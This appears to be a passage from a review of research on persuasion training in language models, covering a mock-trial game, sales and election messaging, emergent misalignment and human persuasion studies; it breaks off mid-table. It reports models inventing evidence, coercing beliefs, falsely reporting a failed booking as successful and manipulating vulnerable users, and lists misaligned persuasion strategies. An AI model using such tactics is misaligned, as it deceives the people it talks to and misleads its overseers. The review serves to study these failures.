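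The fixed list makes fabrication much easier to measure in the courtroom than in an open debate, because checking whether a witness is on the list is simpler than finding out whether a quoted statistic is real.

The prosecutor is instructed to be honest about what it presents. The juror is told that the prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it reveals "is always true", so the juror has no reason to doubt an invented witness and no way to check. The prosecutor's prompt also describes wrongful convictions as a loss for the prosecution, but the reward includes no penalty for them, so the prosecutor is rewarded just as much for convincing the juror that an innocent person is guilty.

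### Eleven misaligned strategies

To see how the arguments changed, Wei and colleagues had a model check each game for 42 persuasion strategies, most from an earlier list by Yi Zeng and colleagues. They classed 31 strategies, such as logical appeals and citing experts, as aligned and the other 11 as misaligned. The misaligned strategies either misstate facts (distortive) or put improper pressure on the receiver (coercive).

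| Type | Strategy | What the sender does |
|---|---|---|
| Distortive | False information | Presents evidence that is not on the list |
| Distortive | Misrepresentation | Distorts an item that is on the list |
| Distortive | False promises | Offers benefits that will never come |
| Distortive | Rumours | Presents hearsay as part of the record |
| Coercive | Belief coercion | Dictates the probability or verdict the receiver should reach |
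| Coercive | Authority impersonation | Speaks as an official who can give the receiver orders |
| Coercive | Procedural manipulation | Misstates the rules, such as who bears the burden of proof |
| Coercive | Social punishment | Uses group pressure to force agreement |
| Coercive | Creating dependency | Makes the receiver reliant on the sender |
| Coercive | Discouragement | Undermines the receiver's confidence |
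| Coercive | Threats | Threatens bad consequences |

Several of these appear in a case from the trained Qwen3-4B. George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a bag of clothes from a sailor they had befriended. The prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was on the list, and the court records end decades before such a video could have existed. The prosecutor also claimed that only Gutteridge could get into the room where the bag was hidden, although a constable had testified that the key was on the outside of the door. Finally, it said that the evidence raised the probability of guilt above 90%, which counts as belief coercion.

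The classification is open to dispute. The aligned list includes time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and priming, which often works without the person noticing. These can bypass someone's judgement and so amount to manipulation. Belief coercion, which is classed as misaligned, covers sentences as mild as "I urge you to update your belief". Withholding evidence that favours the defendant can deceive, but it isn't listed as misaligned because the game allows it. A count of misaligned strategies can therefore miss some of the deception and manipulation in an argument.

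### What changed during training

A stubborn juror starts out 10% sure of guilt. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised this to 59% and Qwen3-8B to 47%. After 100 training updates, both models raised it to about 96% on average.

The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six with a stubborn juror. The models mostly came to rely more on a few strategies, and false information, misrepresentation and belief coercion increased the most.

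Qwen3-4B used false information in 73% of games after training with a neutral juror and in nearly all games after training with a stubborn one. The reason may be that convincing a stubborn juror takes more evidence than the case contains. Suppose that a case has three strong items and that each triples the juror's odds of guilt. A neutral juror starts at odds of 1 to 1, and the three items raise them to 27 to 1, or 96%. A stubborn juror starts at 1 to 9, and the same items raise the odds only to 27 to 9, or 75%. The prosecutor would need two more items of equal strength to reach 96%, and once it has used all the real ones, it would have to make them up. The stubborn juror's instructions may also have contributed, since they call for specific proof, and the prosecutor can add whatever detail it needs to an invented note or video.

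Both models also fabricated substantially more than before in two kinds of conversation they had not trained on. In one, a seller who knows whether a house has features such as a garage or a basement tries to persuade a buyer to view it. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. For Qwen3-8B, the number of fabricated claims more than doubled. But the 28 nutrition games all draw on the same five facts, and the 211 house games on the same five features, so they offer little variety. The model's task in both settings is also to persuade someone, so these results don't show what it would do when simply asked for information.

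The same Qwen model played the juror and audited the arguments, but it had the evidence list only as auditor, so it could check claims that the juror could not. It was told to count only specific, checkable fabrications, such as a named person, a document or a number, and to leave out doubtful cases. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them, but they saw those verdicts before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. None of the 30 games came from a model trained only to shift beliefs, so the human check doesn't cover the arguments that matter most here. Even so, an increase from one fabrication to six is hard to explain by auditing errors alone.

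### Why the reward favours invention

Fabrication could have spread because only dishonest strategies worked. To test this, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games with the stubborn juror, in which they had prompted the models to use a wide range of strategies. For each strategy, they calculated how strongly its use correlated with the juror's final belief. They first removed average differences between cases and between combinations of model and prompt, because some cases are easier to prosecute and some combinations are more persuasive.

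Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief. Logical appeals were also positively associated with it, as was anchoring, which uses the first piece of information as a reference point for what follows. Honest argument could evidently work too, but the reward did not favour it over deception. Wei and colleagues suggest that training then favours whichever effective strategies are easiest to find. Inventing evidence may be especially easy because a prosecutor can always make up another witness when the real ones run out. The analysis can't establish that fabrication itself persuaded the juror, since games with more fabrication may also differ in other ways, such as by containing more confident language.

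This result seems to conflict with He and colleagues' hidden-role games, where reinforcement learning made false statements about the game less common. The difference may be due to what the listeners could check. Other players could contradict a lie about a past vote, but the juror can't disprove anything, so the model is no more likely to be caught inventing a document than voicing a vague suspicion, and the document is more convincing. If this explanation is right, training on outcomes alone favours whichever kind of dishonesty the listener is least able to catch. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same model against jurors with and without access to the evidence.

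### Whether the model recognises its inventions

Wei and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fabricated claim. They call it deception when the model recognises that the evidence doesn't support a claim but presents it anyway, and hallucination when the model mistakes the claim for part of the record. To tell these apart, they took 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training (the start, after 50 updates and after 100). They then asked all three versions of the model whether each claim was a true fact about the case.

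They asked the question in two ways. In the first, the model saw only the case file and the claim. In the second, the model was again playing the prosecutor, and the judge interrupted its argument to require a truthful answer for the record.

Training made the fabrications more obvious, since every version of the model recognised later ones more easily than early ones. But it also made the model worse at recognising fabrications, so later versions made more mistakes on the same set of claims. All versions made more mistakes when acting as prosecutor than when given only the case file.

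An early fabrication can be slight, as in an example about Francis Smith, who was tried in 1804 for killing Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith, where there had been rumours of a ghost. The claim being tested was that no one had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. This is much easier to mistake for a fact than a claim about a surveillance video. It is also a borderline case, because the audit's instructions exclude claims about what nobody saw.

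The description "the model lies" therefore fits only the claims that the model rejects when asked about them outside the argument. It accepts other claims even when it has the case file in front of it and no juror to persuade. The model may also make claims without regard to whether they are true. The reward never depended on a claim's truth, so training didn't encourage the model to track it. By Ward's behavioural test, such a model doesn't believe what it says, but it isn't hiding a truth it knows either.

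The test has two weaknesses. Every claim in it was false, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would appear to have lost the ability to recognise fabrications. A model answering in the prosecutor's role might also have been continuing its argument. Poor recognition can't be the main cause of the misaligned strategies, because when Wei and colleagues trained models to spot fabrications almost perfectly, the models used about as many of those strategies as before.

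### Competing for sales, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded persuasion in settings closer to ordinary commerce and politics. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models in every prompt to stay faithful to the source. The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people, who each explained what they thought of the two versions and chose one.

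El and Zou trained on these choices in two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* discards the less popular version and trains the model to imitate the winner, including the reasoning the model wrote before it. *Text feedback* does the same but also trains the model to predict what the simulated people thought of both versions, so the model learns from the audience's reasons as well as its choice.

The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o, look for harmful content in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience had no preference between the trained and untrained models.

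| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Harm counted | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Deceptive marketing | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Deceptive marketing | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
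| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In five of the six rows, the model became both more popular and more often deceptive. In a typical sales example, the untrained model wrote a pitch for a watch case without mentioning its material. After training with text feedback, the model praised the case's soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The share of campaign statements containing populist language also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

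The paper's abstract makes these changes sound larger. The 188.6% rise in disinformation it reports on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. The abstract also pairs figures from different experiments. It gives Llama's 6.3% increase in sales after rejection fine-tuning alongside Llama's 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing after text feedback, but the rise after rejection fine-tuning was 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

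El and Zou also defined "disinformation" narrowly. They checked only whether a message contained numbers that were absent from its source, as when a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78, so they would miss a false story without numbers. Qwen's increase in deceptive marketing amounts to about four pitches in 1,024, so a few messages could change the result substantially. They repeated the check three times, which shows how consistent the checking model was but not how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

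When the researchers replaced the simulated people's biographies with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the trained models still won more often. Averaged over both models and methods, deceptive marketing rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training for popularity therefore seems to increase exaggeration and populism fairly reliably, while its effect on invented figures depends on the model and the audience.

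These increases are much smaller than those in the courtroom. This may be partly because El and Zou's models made a single pass through examples they had written before training, so they couldn't build on a newly discovered fabrication as the prosecutor could. They also wrote one paragraph per product or candidate, which leaves less room for invention than three long arguments.

### Persuasion training presented as honest

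Llama's social media posts show that a model can become more persuasive while inventing fewer figures. Other researchers have set out to train models to persuade in ways that are truthful by design. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. The theory describes how a sender can gain from choosing what a receiver will learn, even if the receiver is rational and knows what the sender wants.

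Suppose one defendant in five is guilty and a juror convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. Without further information, the juror acquits everyone. A prosecutor publicly commits to an investigation that will incriminate every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 20 who are guilty and 20 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the juror convicts all 40. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants, even though the prosecutor says nothing false and the juror knows how the investigation works.

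The prosecutor in this example is honest because a public commitment prevents it from misreporting the result. A language model that writes free text is not bound by any such commitment. Cheng and You trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to argue for claims taken from online debates and other collections of arguments. A second model rated its stance on a seven-point scale, and the reward was how far that stance moved toward the claim from its starting point. This belief-shift reward is much like the one in the courtroom and doesn't depend on whether the arguments are true.

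Training raised the average shift in the listener's beliefs over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points. Cheng and You say their framework focuses on truthful persuasion, and they found that the models they evaluated relied mostly on evidence, credibility and impact. But an argument can appeal to evidence by quoting an invented statistic. They report no check for fabrication in the main text, and such a check would be difficult in open debates without a fixed list of facts. The study therefore shows that reinforcement learning can make a small model more persuasive, but it doesn't show whether the model also becomes more deceptive.

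Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, tackle the problem of credit that Zhang and colleagues ran into, in which a single result at the end doesn't show which turn helped. After each reply from the simulated listener, they ask it three yes-or-no questions on the side: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. The persuader never sees these questions. For each one, the researchers subtract the probability that the listener would answer "no" from the probability that it would answer "yes". The average over the three questions is the belief *B*, which lies between −1 and 1, and the reward for turn *t* is

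*r*ₜ = (*B*ₜ − *B*ₜ₋₁) / 2

If the listener's belief goes from −0.4 to 0 and then to 0.2, the two turns earn 0.2 and 0.1. The sum of 0.3 depends only on where the belief started and ended, but rewarding each turn separately lets the model learn which turn changed the belief. Training also rewards the final decision, because otherwise the persuader could keep the listener receptive without ever asking for an answer.

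The listeners in this study are harder to wear down than most. Each has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a threat to its identity or a dislike of being told what to do, and is instructed to become more resistant if the persuader repeats itself or applies pressure. The trained Qwen3-4B won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best result without the turn-by-turn reward and 25.8% for the best untrained model. Rejection rates were similarly low for all of them, between 4% and 11%, so the training mainly helped to win over undecided listeners.

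A listener that resists pressure should make some coercive strategies less effective, but it doesn't protect against fabrication, because none of the three questions asks whether the persuader's claims are true. The method could include a question about feeling pressured, but Liu and colleagues didn't use one. Rewarding single turns may even help the model learn to lie faster, since a lie that convinces the listener is now rewarded immediately, instead of the credit being spread across the whole conversation.

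### What simulated listeners cannot show

In all of these experiments, a model plays the listener during training, and the choice of listener can affect the size of the belief shift more than the training does. Before training their small model, Cheng and You tested it on three listeners. Over three rounds, it shifted the beliefs of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.21 points, Qwen2.5-7B by 0.80 and Mistral-7B by 1.34. Training added at most 0.33 points with any of them. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and models trained to reason were harder to persuade. A large belief shift may therefore be due more to an easily persuaded listener than to a skilled persuader.

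Models can be easily swayed even about things they know. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on multiple-choice questions from a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It answered 55.9% correctly at first, but only 27.3% after three rounds of misleading persuasion. Persuasion towards the right answers raised its accuracy to 93.5%. A model trained to persuade a listener this easily swayed will be rewarded for false arguments about as readily as for sound ones.

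People are also persuaded by different things than models are. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's mind with whether real people had changed theirs, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to how closely an argument kept to the topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A model trained to persuade such a listener could learn to overvalue official-looking documents and undervalue emotional appeals. The courtroom results may therefore overstate how well invented evidence would work on people, and may miss manipulation that a model would learn from a human audience.

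Real listeners can also find out later that someone misled them. A buyer who visits a house will notice that it lacks the promised garage, but the reward in these experiments doesn't account for anything that happens after the conversation. El and Zou suggest that training on feedback from real users might reduce deception, because people can use outside knowledge to recognise and penalise false claims. This would help only with claims that people can check before they give feedback.

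Some evidence suggests that the gains don't depend entirely on the simulated audience. In El and Zou's study, people comparing product descriptions preferred the trained Llama's 56% of the time, close to its win rate in simulation, though this doesn't show that they preferred the deceptive ones. El and Zou also point out that shoppers may soon leave purchases to AI assistants. A sales model trained against simulated customers would then face much the same kind of listener in deployment.

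## Whether deceptive training data makes a model dishonest in general

A model that has learned to frame innocent players or invent witnesses might do so only in games and mock trials, or it might become less honest with everyone. Training could change three things, and each needs its own evidence:

- *Skill*: the model's lies succeed more often. An experimenter can instruct the model to lie before and after training and count how often the same listener believes it.
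- *Readiness*: the model lies more often when it would gain by lying and nobody has told it to.
- *General dishonesty*: the model's conduct gets worse in tasks unlike those it trained on, such as answering factual questions.

All three also call for a comparison model with similar training on honest data, because almost any further training changes how a model answers.

### Lying on request and lying for gain

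*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares instructed lies with unprompted ones in customer service. In a typical case, a customer is entitled to a refund to their card that the company would rather not pay. The researchers first ask the model, with no customer present, whether the refund is due, and score only the cases it gets right, so that a false denial can't be due to ignorance. They then either give the model a business reason to refuse or instruct it to refuse and make up an explanation.

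With a distrustful customer, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of cases when it had only a business reason to lie and in 88% when it was told to lie. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53% and 86% of cases, and GPT-5.5 never lied in either condition. How willingly a model lies on request is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will lie unprompted. Among the 11 models that lied most often for gain, about 18% of those lies worked on distrustful customers, compared with 58% on trusting ones.

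The researchers also fine-tuned a few open models on such conversations. Training towards honesty reduced lying for gain, but training towards the company's interests did not significantly increase it. Training graded on deception didn't make the models lie for gain more often, but in conversations without the business incentive, their lies succeeded more often. This is some evidence that models can get better at lying without becoming readier to lie. But the experiments were small and could have missed a modest increase in readiness.

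The skill that models learn from games also seems narrow. In He and colleagues' experiment, practice at hiding a role did not help against an unfamiliar opponent. The researchers also entered their trained models in a tournament of 17 games against nine other models. The trained models' ratings rose in hidden-role games but did not change significantly in bluffing games. In bargaining games, ratings rose for two of the three model sizes.

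### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that narrow training can damage a model's general conduct comes from experiments with computer code. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The trained models also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*.

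*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives one measure of the spread. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the misaligned models answered only 47.4% of questions correctly, fewer than before the training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, with some questions affected much more than others.

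One explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would write such code, and then behaves like that assistant elsewhere. If so, the training should do less damage when there is an innocent reason for the code. Betley's team tested this with a control dataset in which users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned.

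Dubiński and colleagues found that the control had not removed the effect entirely. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the control data and asked them open-ended questions, such as what they would wish for. With ordinary wording, almost none of the answers were misaligned. But when the researchers added that they were preparing materials for a class and had legitimate purposes, 7.1% were misaligned. One model, asked about gender roles in such a context, replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording, so the added sentences alone did not cause the misalignment. The result depends on the model, because GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

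Mixing in harmless data had a similar effect. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The model had learned to give misaligned answers only when something in the conversation resembled the harmful examples.

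### From wrong answers to lies under pressure

Insecure code is harmful, but it isn't a lie in the ordinary sense. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether emergent misalignment extends to dishonesty. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on code, mathematics or medical advice, using a correct, subtly bad or severely bad version of each dataset.

The researchers used two tests of honesty. MASK first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise, for example by having it sell a product it knows is under investigation for harmful substances. DeceptionBench looks for cases where the model's written reasoning agrees with its earlier belief but its final answer does not.

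On the part of MASK that asks for facts, the model trained on bad mathematics scored 34.3 for honesty, compared with 56.9 for the one trained on correct mathematics. Bad medical advice lowered the score from 55.1 to 38.0. But bad mathematics did not reduce honesty on the part that asks for disinformation. The results on DeceptionBench were also mixed. The table shows how often each model deceived, compared with 26.9% before any of this training.

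| Training data | Correct version | Subtly bad | Severely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medical advice | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

Only the medical data shows a steady and sizeable increase in deception. Training on the severely insecure code left the model about as deceptive as before.

Hu and colleagues then mixed bad medical advice into an ordinary instruction-following dataset to see how little would make a model less honest. With 1% bad examples, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B on MASK fell by 25% from its original level, while Llama's fell by only 8%. The abstract's claim that 1% is enough to reduce honesty by more than 20% therefore holds for Qwen but not for Llama. On DeceptionBench, Llama deceived less often with 5% bad examples (21.1%) than with none (25.7%), and a clear increase appeared only at 30%, so these results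 show no single threshold below which bad data is safe. The models' scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would not notice the problem.

In a third experiment, Llama played a therapist to simulated users, some of whom wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as a return to heavy drinking. The users rated the conversations, and the researchers trained Llama to imitate the highest-rated ones. Its deception rate on DeceptionBench was 27.9% when none of the users were biased in this way, 30.5% when a tenth were and 36.5% when all were. The increase with a tenth, which the paper emphasises, is the weakest part of the result. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had about 180 questions, so that increase is only about five answers. The rate was also lower, at 28.8%, when a fifth of the users were biased. The increase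 is more convincing when half or more were.

### What a game label might change

The bad examples in Hu and colleagues' datasets look like sincere help. In a record of Diplomacy, by contrast, the rules explain why players lie, much as the security class explains the insecure code. By analogy, training on lies labelled as moves in a game should do less damage to a model's honesty in ordinary conversation than training on the same lies presented as help. The label would have to be in the training text, because a description on the dataset's download page can't affect what the model learns.

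The control also suggests that a model trained on labelled Diplomacy lies could behave well in most conversations but still deceive when a user mentions allies and rivals, starts a role-play or asks for help with a real negotiation. A negotiation for a client could closely resemble the training data, even though the other side has not agreed to play a game.

The analogy is imperfect because a user who asks for insecure code knows what they are getting, whereas Germany believed Italy's "Consider it done". Even with a label, a model that imitates Italy's messages practises misleading the person it is talking to. The code control involves no such deception, so it may make game data look safer than it is.

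Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, presented the same harmful text in different ways, but in the model's prompt rather than its training data. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it one of 64 questions, many on unrelated topics. The share of misaligned replies was below 1% when the advice appeared as documents to consult, and about 30 percentage points higher when it appeared as an assistant's earlier answers. Labelling the advice as negative examples or as other people's cases also kept the model from copying it. But when the researchers asked the model to continue in the style of the documents, 68% of its replies were misaligned.

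Several other models showed no difference between the two presentations, and none of these tests changed a model's weights. If fine-tuning works similarly, the risk depends on whether a lie appears as something to imitate or as something to examine. Training a detector on Diplomacy messages, with the lies used only as input, would then be much safer than training a model to write them.

No published study seems to have fine-tuned models on the same deceptive messages with and without a game label. In the closest study, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them, a technique called inoculation prompting. When they repeated the instruction after training, between 12% and 22% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This suggests that a label can confine the misalignment to conversations that contain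 it, but it doesn't show how a label would work when the lies are strategic and part of a long exchange.

### Learning which users to deceive

A model can also become more likely to deceive without being trained on deceptive examples. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to disapprove when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

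In another task, the model advised people tempted by drugs, violence or theft. The researchers wrote a small share of these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and had them approve when it encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and manipulate them by encouraging the behaviour, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

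Ordinary tests would easily miss this. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training. A test of the therapist on a realistic mix of 100 users would include only about two whom it had learned to exploit. When Williams and colleagues asked the model to reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor looking for an admitted intent to harm would rarely find one.

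The harmful behaviour carried over to other scenarios of the same kind, and often to different kinds of task. This is evidence that the model was ready to behave harmfully beyond the training scenarios, though all of the tasks offered a reward for pleasing the user. All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some to reward harm, so the experiment shows what a model can learn if such users exist, but not how common they are.

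### How far the evidence applies to games

Game and negotiation data combines features of all these studies. Imitating human players resembles Hu and colleagues' training on bad examples, except that the game provides a reason for the lies. Reinforcement learning on wins resembles Williams and colleagues' training on approval, since in both cases a model can discover deception because it is rewarded. Most messages are honest, but that is only partly reassuring. Lies make up 4.5% of the Diplomacy training messages, more than the 1% of bad medical advice that affected Qwen, and the fish recipes suggest that honest examples may confine the problem without removing it.

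The direct evidence so far shows that deception carries over to tasks with similar incentives, but it does not show general dishonesty. The prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' study invented more facts in tasks they weren't trained on, but those tasks also called for persuasion. The model trained by He and colleagues did not become significantly less truthful in AI-LieDar. Neither team reports the tests that would best reveal general dishonesty, such as running MASK before and after training and comparing the results with those of a model trained on games without deception.

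*Four Bridges* (2026) provides evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from questions about a model's own conduct to a game. One player in the game has information that the others lack, and eight frontier models deceived in 73% of cases on average. Two methods developed to make models answer those questions more honestly also reduced deception in the game. The researchers speculate that models acquire deceptive tendencies in training and will show them wherever similar incentives arise. Dishonesty learned in a game might therefore spread to ordinary questions, but the experiment did not test this.

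A model that deceives often in games may not deceive often elsewhere. Claude Fable 5 still deceived often in this game when the other players knew that one of them had extra information, while Claude Opus 4.8, from the same developer, almost never lied in the customer-service test. This contrast is only suggestive because both the models and the tests differ. A developer could check directly by giving one model both tests before and after training it on games, and by adding real negotiations, where a tendency learned from games seems most likely to appear.

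Further training can hide such a tendency without fully removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples. Afterward, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned when it was asked to format them like code.

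## Effects measured on people

Most of the experiments so far used models as listeners, so they don't measure how much persuasion data would help a model influence people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. They trained models on records of persuasive conversations, then had the models talk with people about British politics. The study involved 76,977 UK adults and covered 707 political issues.

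### From conversations to training data

Each participant talked with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Before and after the conversation, the participant answered the same three questions about that position on a scale from 0 to 100. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven, or about nine minutes. The researchers compared the final answers with those of a control group that had no such conversation. An effect of 10 points means that participants who talked with the model agreed with the position 10 points more afterward, on average, than the control group did.

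The first of the three experiments produced tens of thousands of conversations, each paired with a measure of how much the person's opinion had changed. Hackenburg and colleagues used these records in two ways. First, they selected 9,270 highly persuasive conversations and fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, to imitate them.

They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a *reward model*, which produces a score instead of a reply. Given a conversation up to a certain point, it predicted how persuasive the whole conversation would be. When a persuading model talked with a new participant, it drafted at least 12 replies at each turn. The reward model scored each draft together with the conversation so far, and the participant saw only the draft with the highest score.

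This method chooses among the persuading model's drafts without changing the model. It is closer to the planner that Lewis and colleagues gave their negotiators, which also chose among drafts, than to the reinforcement learning that produced the fabricating prosecutor. Reinforcement learning on the same scores might make a model even more persuasive, or more dishonest, but the experiment did not test that.

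### What the data added

The table compares the two uses of the data with other ways of making a model more persuasive. The values are differences in percentage points.

| Change | Models | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | Open Llama models | +2.32 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | Commercial models | +0.63 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | Open Llama models | +0.26 (could be zero) |
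| A prompt asking for facts and evidence, instead of a basic one | All | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | All (estimated trend) | +1.59 |
| Information about the participant | All | +0.43 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | GPT-4o | +3.50 |

Imitation may have added so little because some of the selected conversations probably succeeded only with easily persuaded people, and the model was not trained on the failures. The reward model was trained on about six times as many conversations. The improvement therefore came from using the measured change in belief to choose between replies, not from the example dialogues alone.

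The gain was largest for models that were less persuasive to begin with. The reward model raised Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The abstract's figure for post-training, an increase in persuasiveness of as much as 51%, is close to this one case and well above the typical gain. For commercial models, the reward model made no difference in one experiment (−0.08 points) and a small one in the next (+0.80). The researchers suggest that these models' replies vary less, so the reward model has less to choose from.

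For the commercial models of early 2025, training on the data thus added less persuasiveness than asking the model to use facts, which anyone can do. This comparison matters for decisions about releasing such data. A better training method might produce a larger effect. The reward model only compared replies written under the same prompt, so it could not switch to a more effective strategy, and Hackenburg and colleagues think their result is likely a lower bound. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o also shows that a developer's further training can matter more than any of the methods the team tried, though outsiders don't know what that training contained.

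Personal information had less effect than many people had feared. The team tried adding it to the prompt, the imitation data and the reward model, and none of these methods gained as much as one point. The models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and the trained versions also received details such as age, education and party. This is somewhat reassuring about political arguments tailored to individuals, but it doesn't rule out the targeting that Williams and colleagues observed, in which a model learned to recognise the few users who would reward harmful advice.

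All of this data came from models arguing with people about policy. It contains no alliances or betrayals, so the results don't show what records of Diplomacy or Werewolf games would add.

### More claims and less accuracy

The most persuasive conversations tended to contain the most factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated strongly with those of two professional fact-checkers (0.84). The team counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

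Most changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the share of accurate claims in the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. When the researchers prompted the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Imitation raised accuracy by 4.9 points but added almost nothing to persuasion. In the 500 conversations that the team predicted would be most persuasive, models shifted opinions by 15.9 points and made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had between five and six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

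The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims. A model that tries to state many facts probably runs out of accurate ones and starts making errors.

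The number of claims may not explain the reward model's whole effect. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation in the Llama models, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 points of its 2.32-point effect. It presumably also favoured claims that were more relevant or better presented.

These errors are harder to interpret than the prosecutor's inventions. Wei and colleagues could check each claim against a list the model had been given, but checking claims against the web doesn't show whether a falsehood was deliberate or a mistake. The study shows that the training made models less reliable, but not that it made them more deceptive.

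### Models against skilled persuaders

It is unclear how much persuasion data could add to a model that already argues better than people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of human persuaders. The researchers didn't train the models on persuasion data, but gave them the fact-based prompt that had worked best in the earlier study. The paper is a preprint, first released in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and since revised.

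Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a partner, without knowing whether the partner was a person or a model. Participants in the control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and did an average of eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The models' lead, in points |
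|---|---|---|
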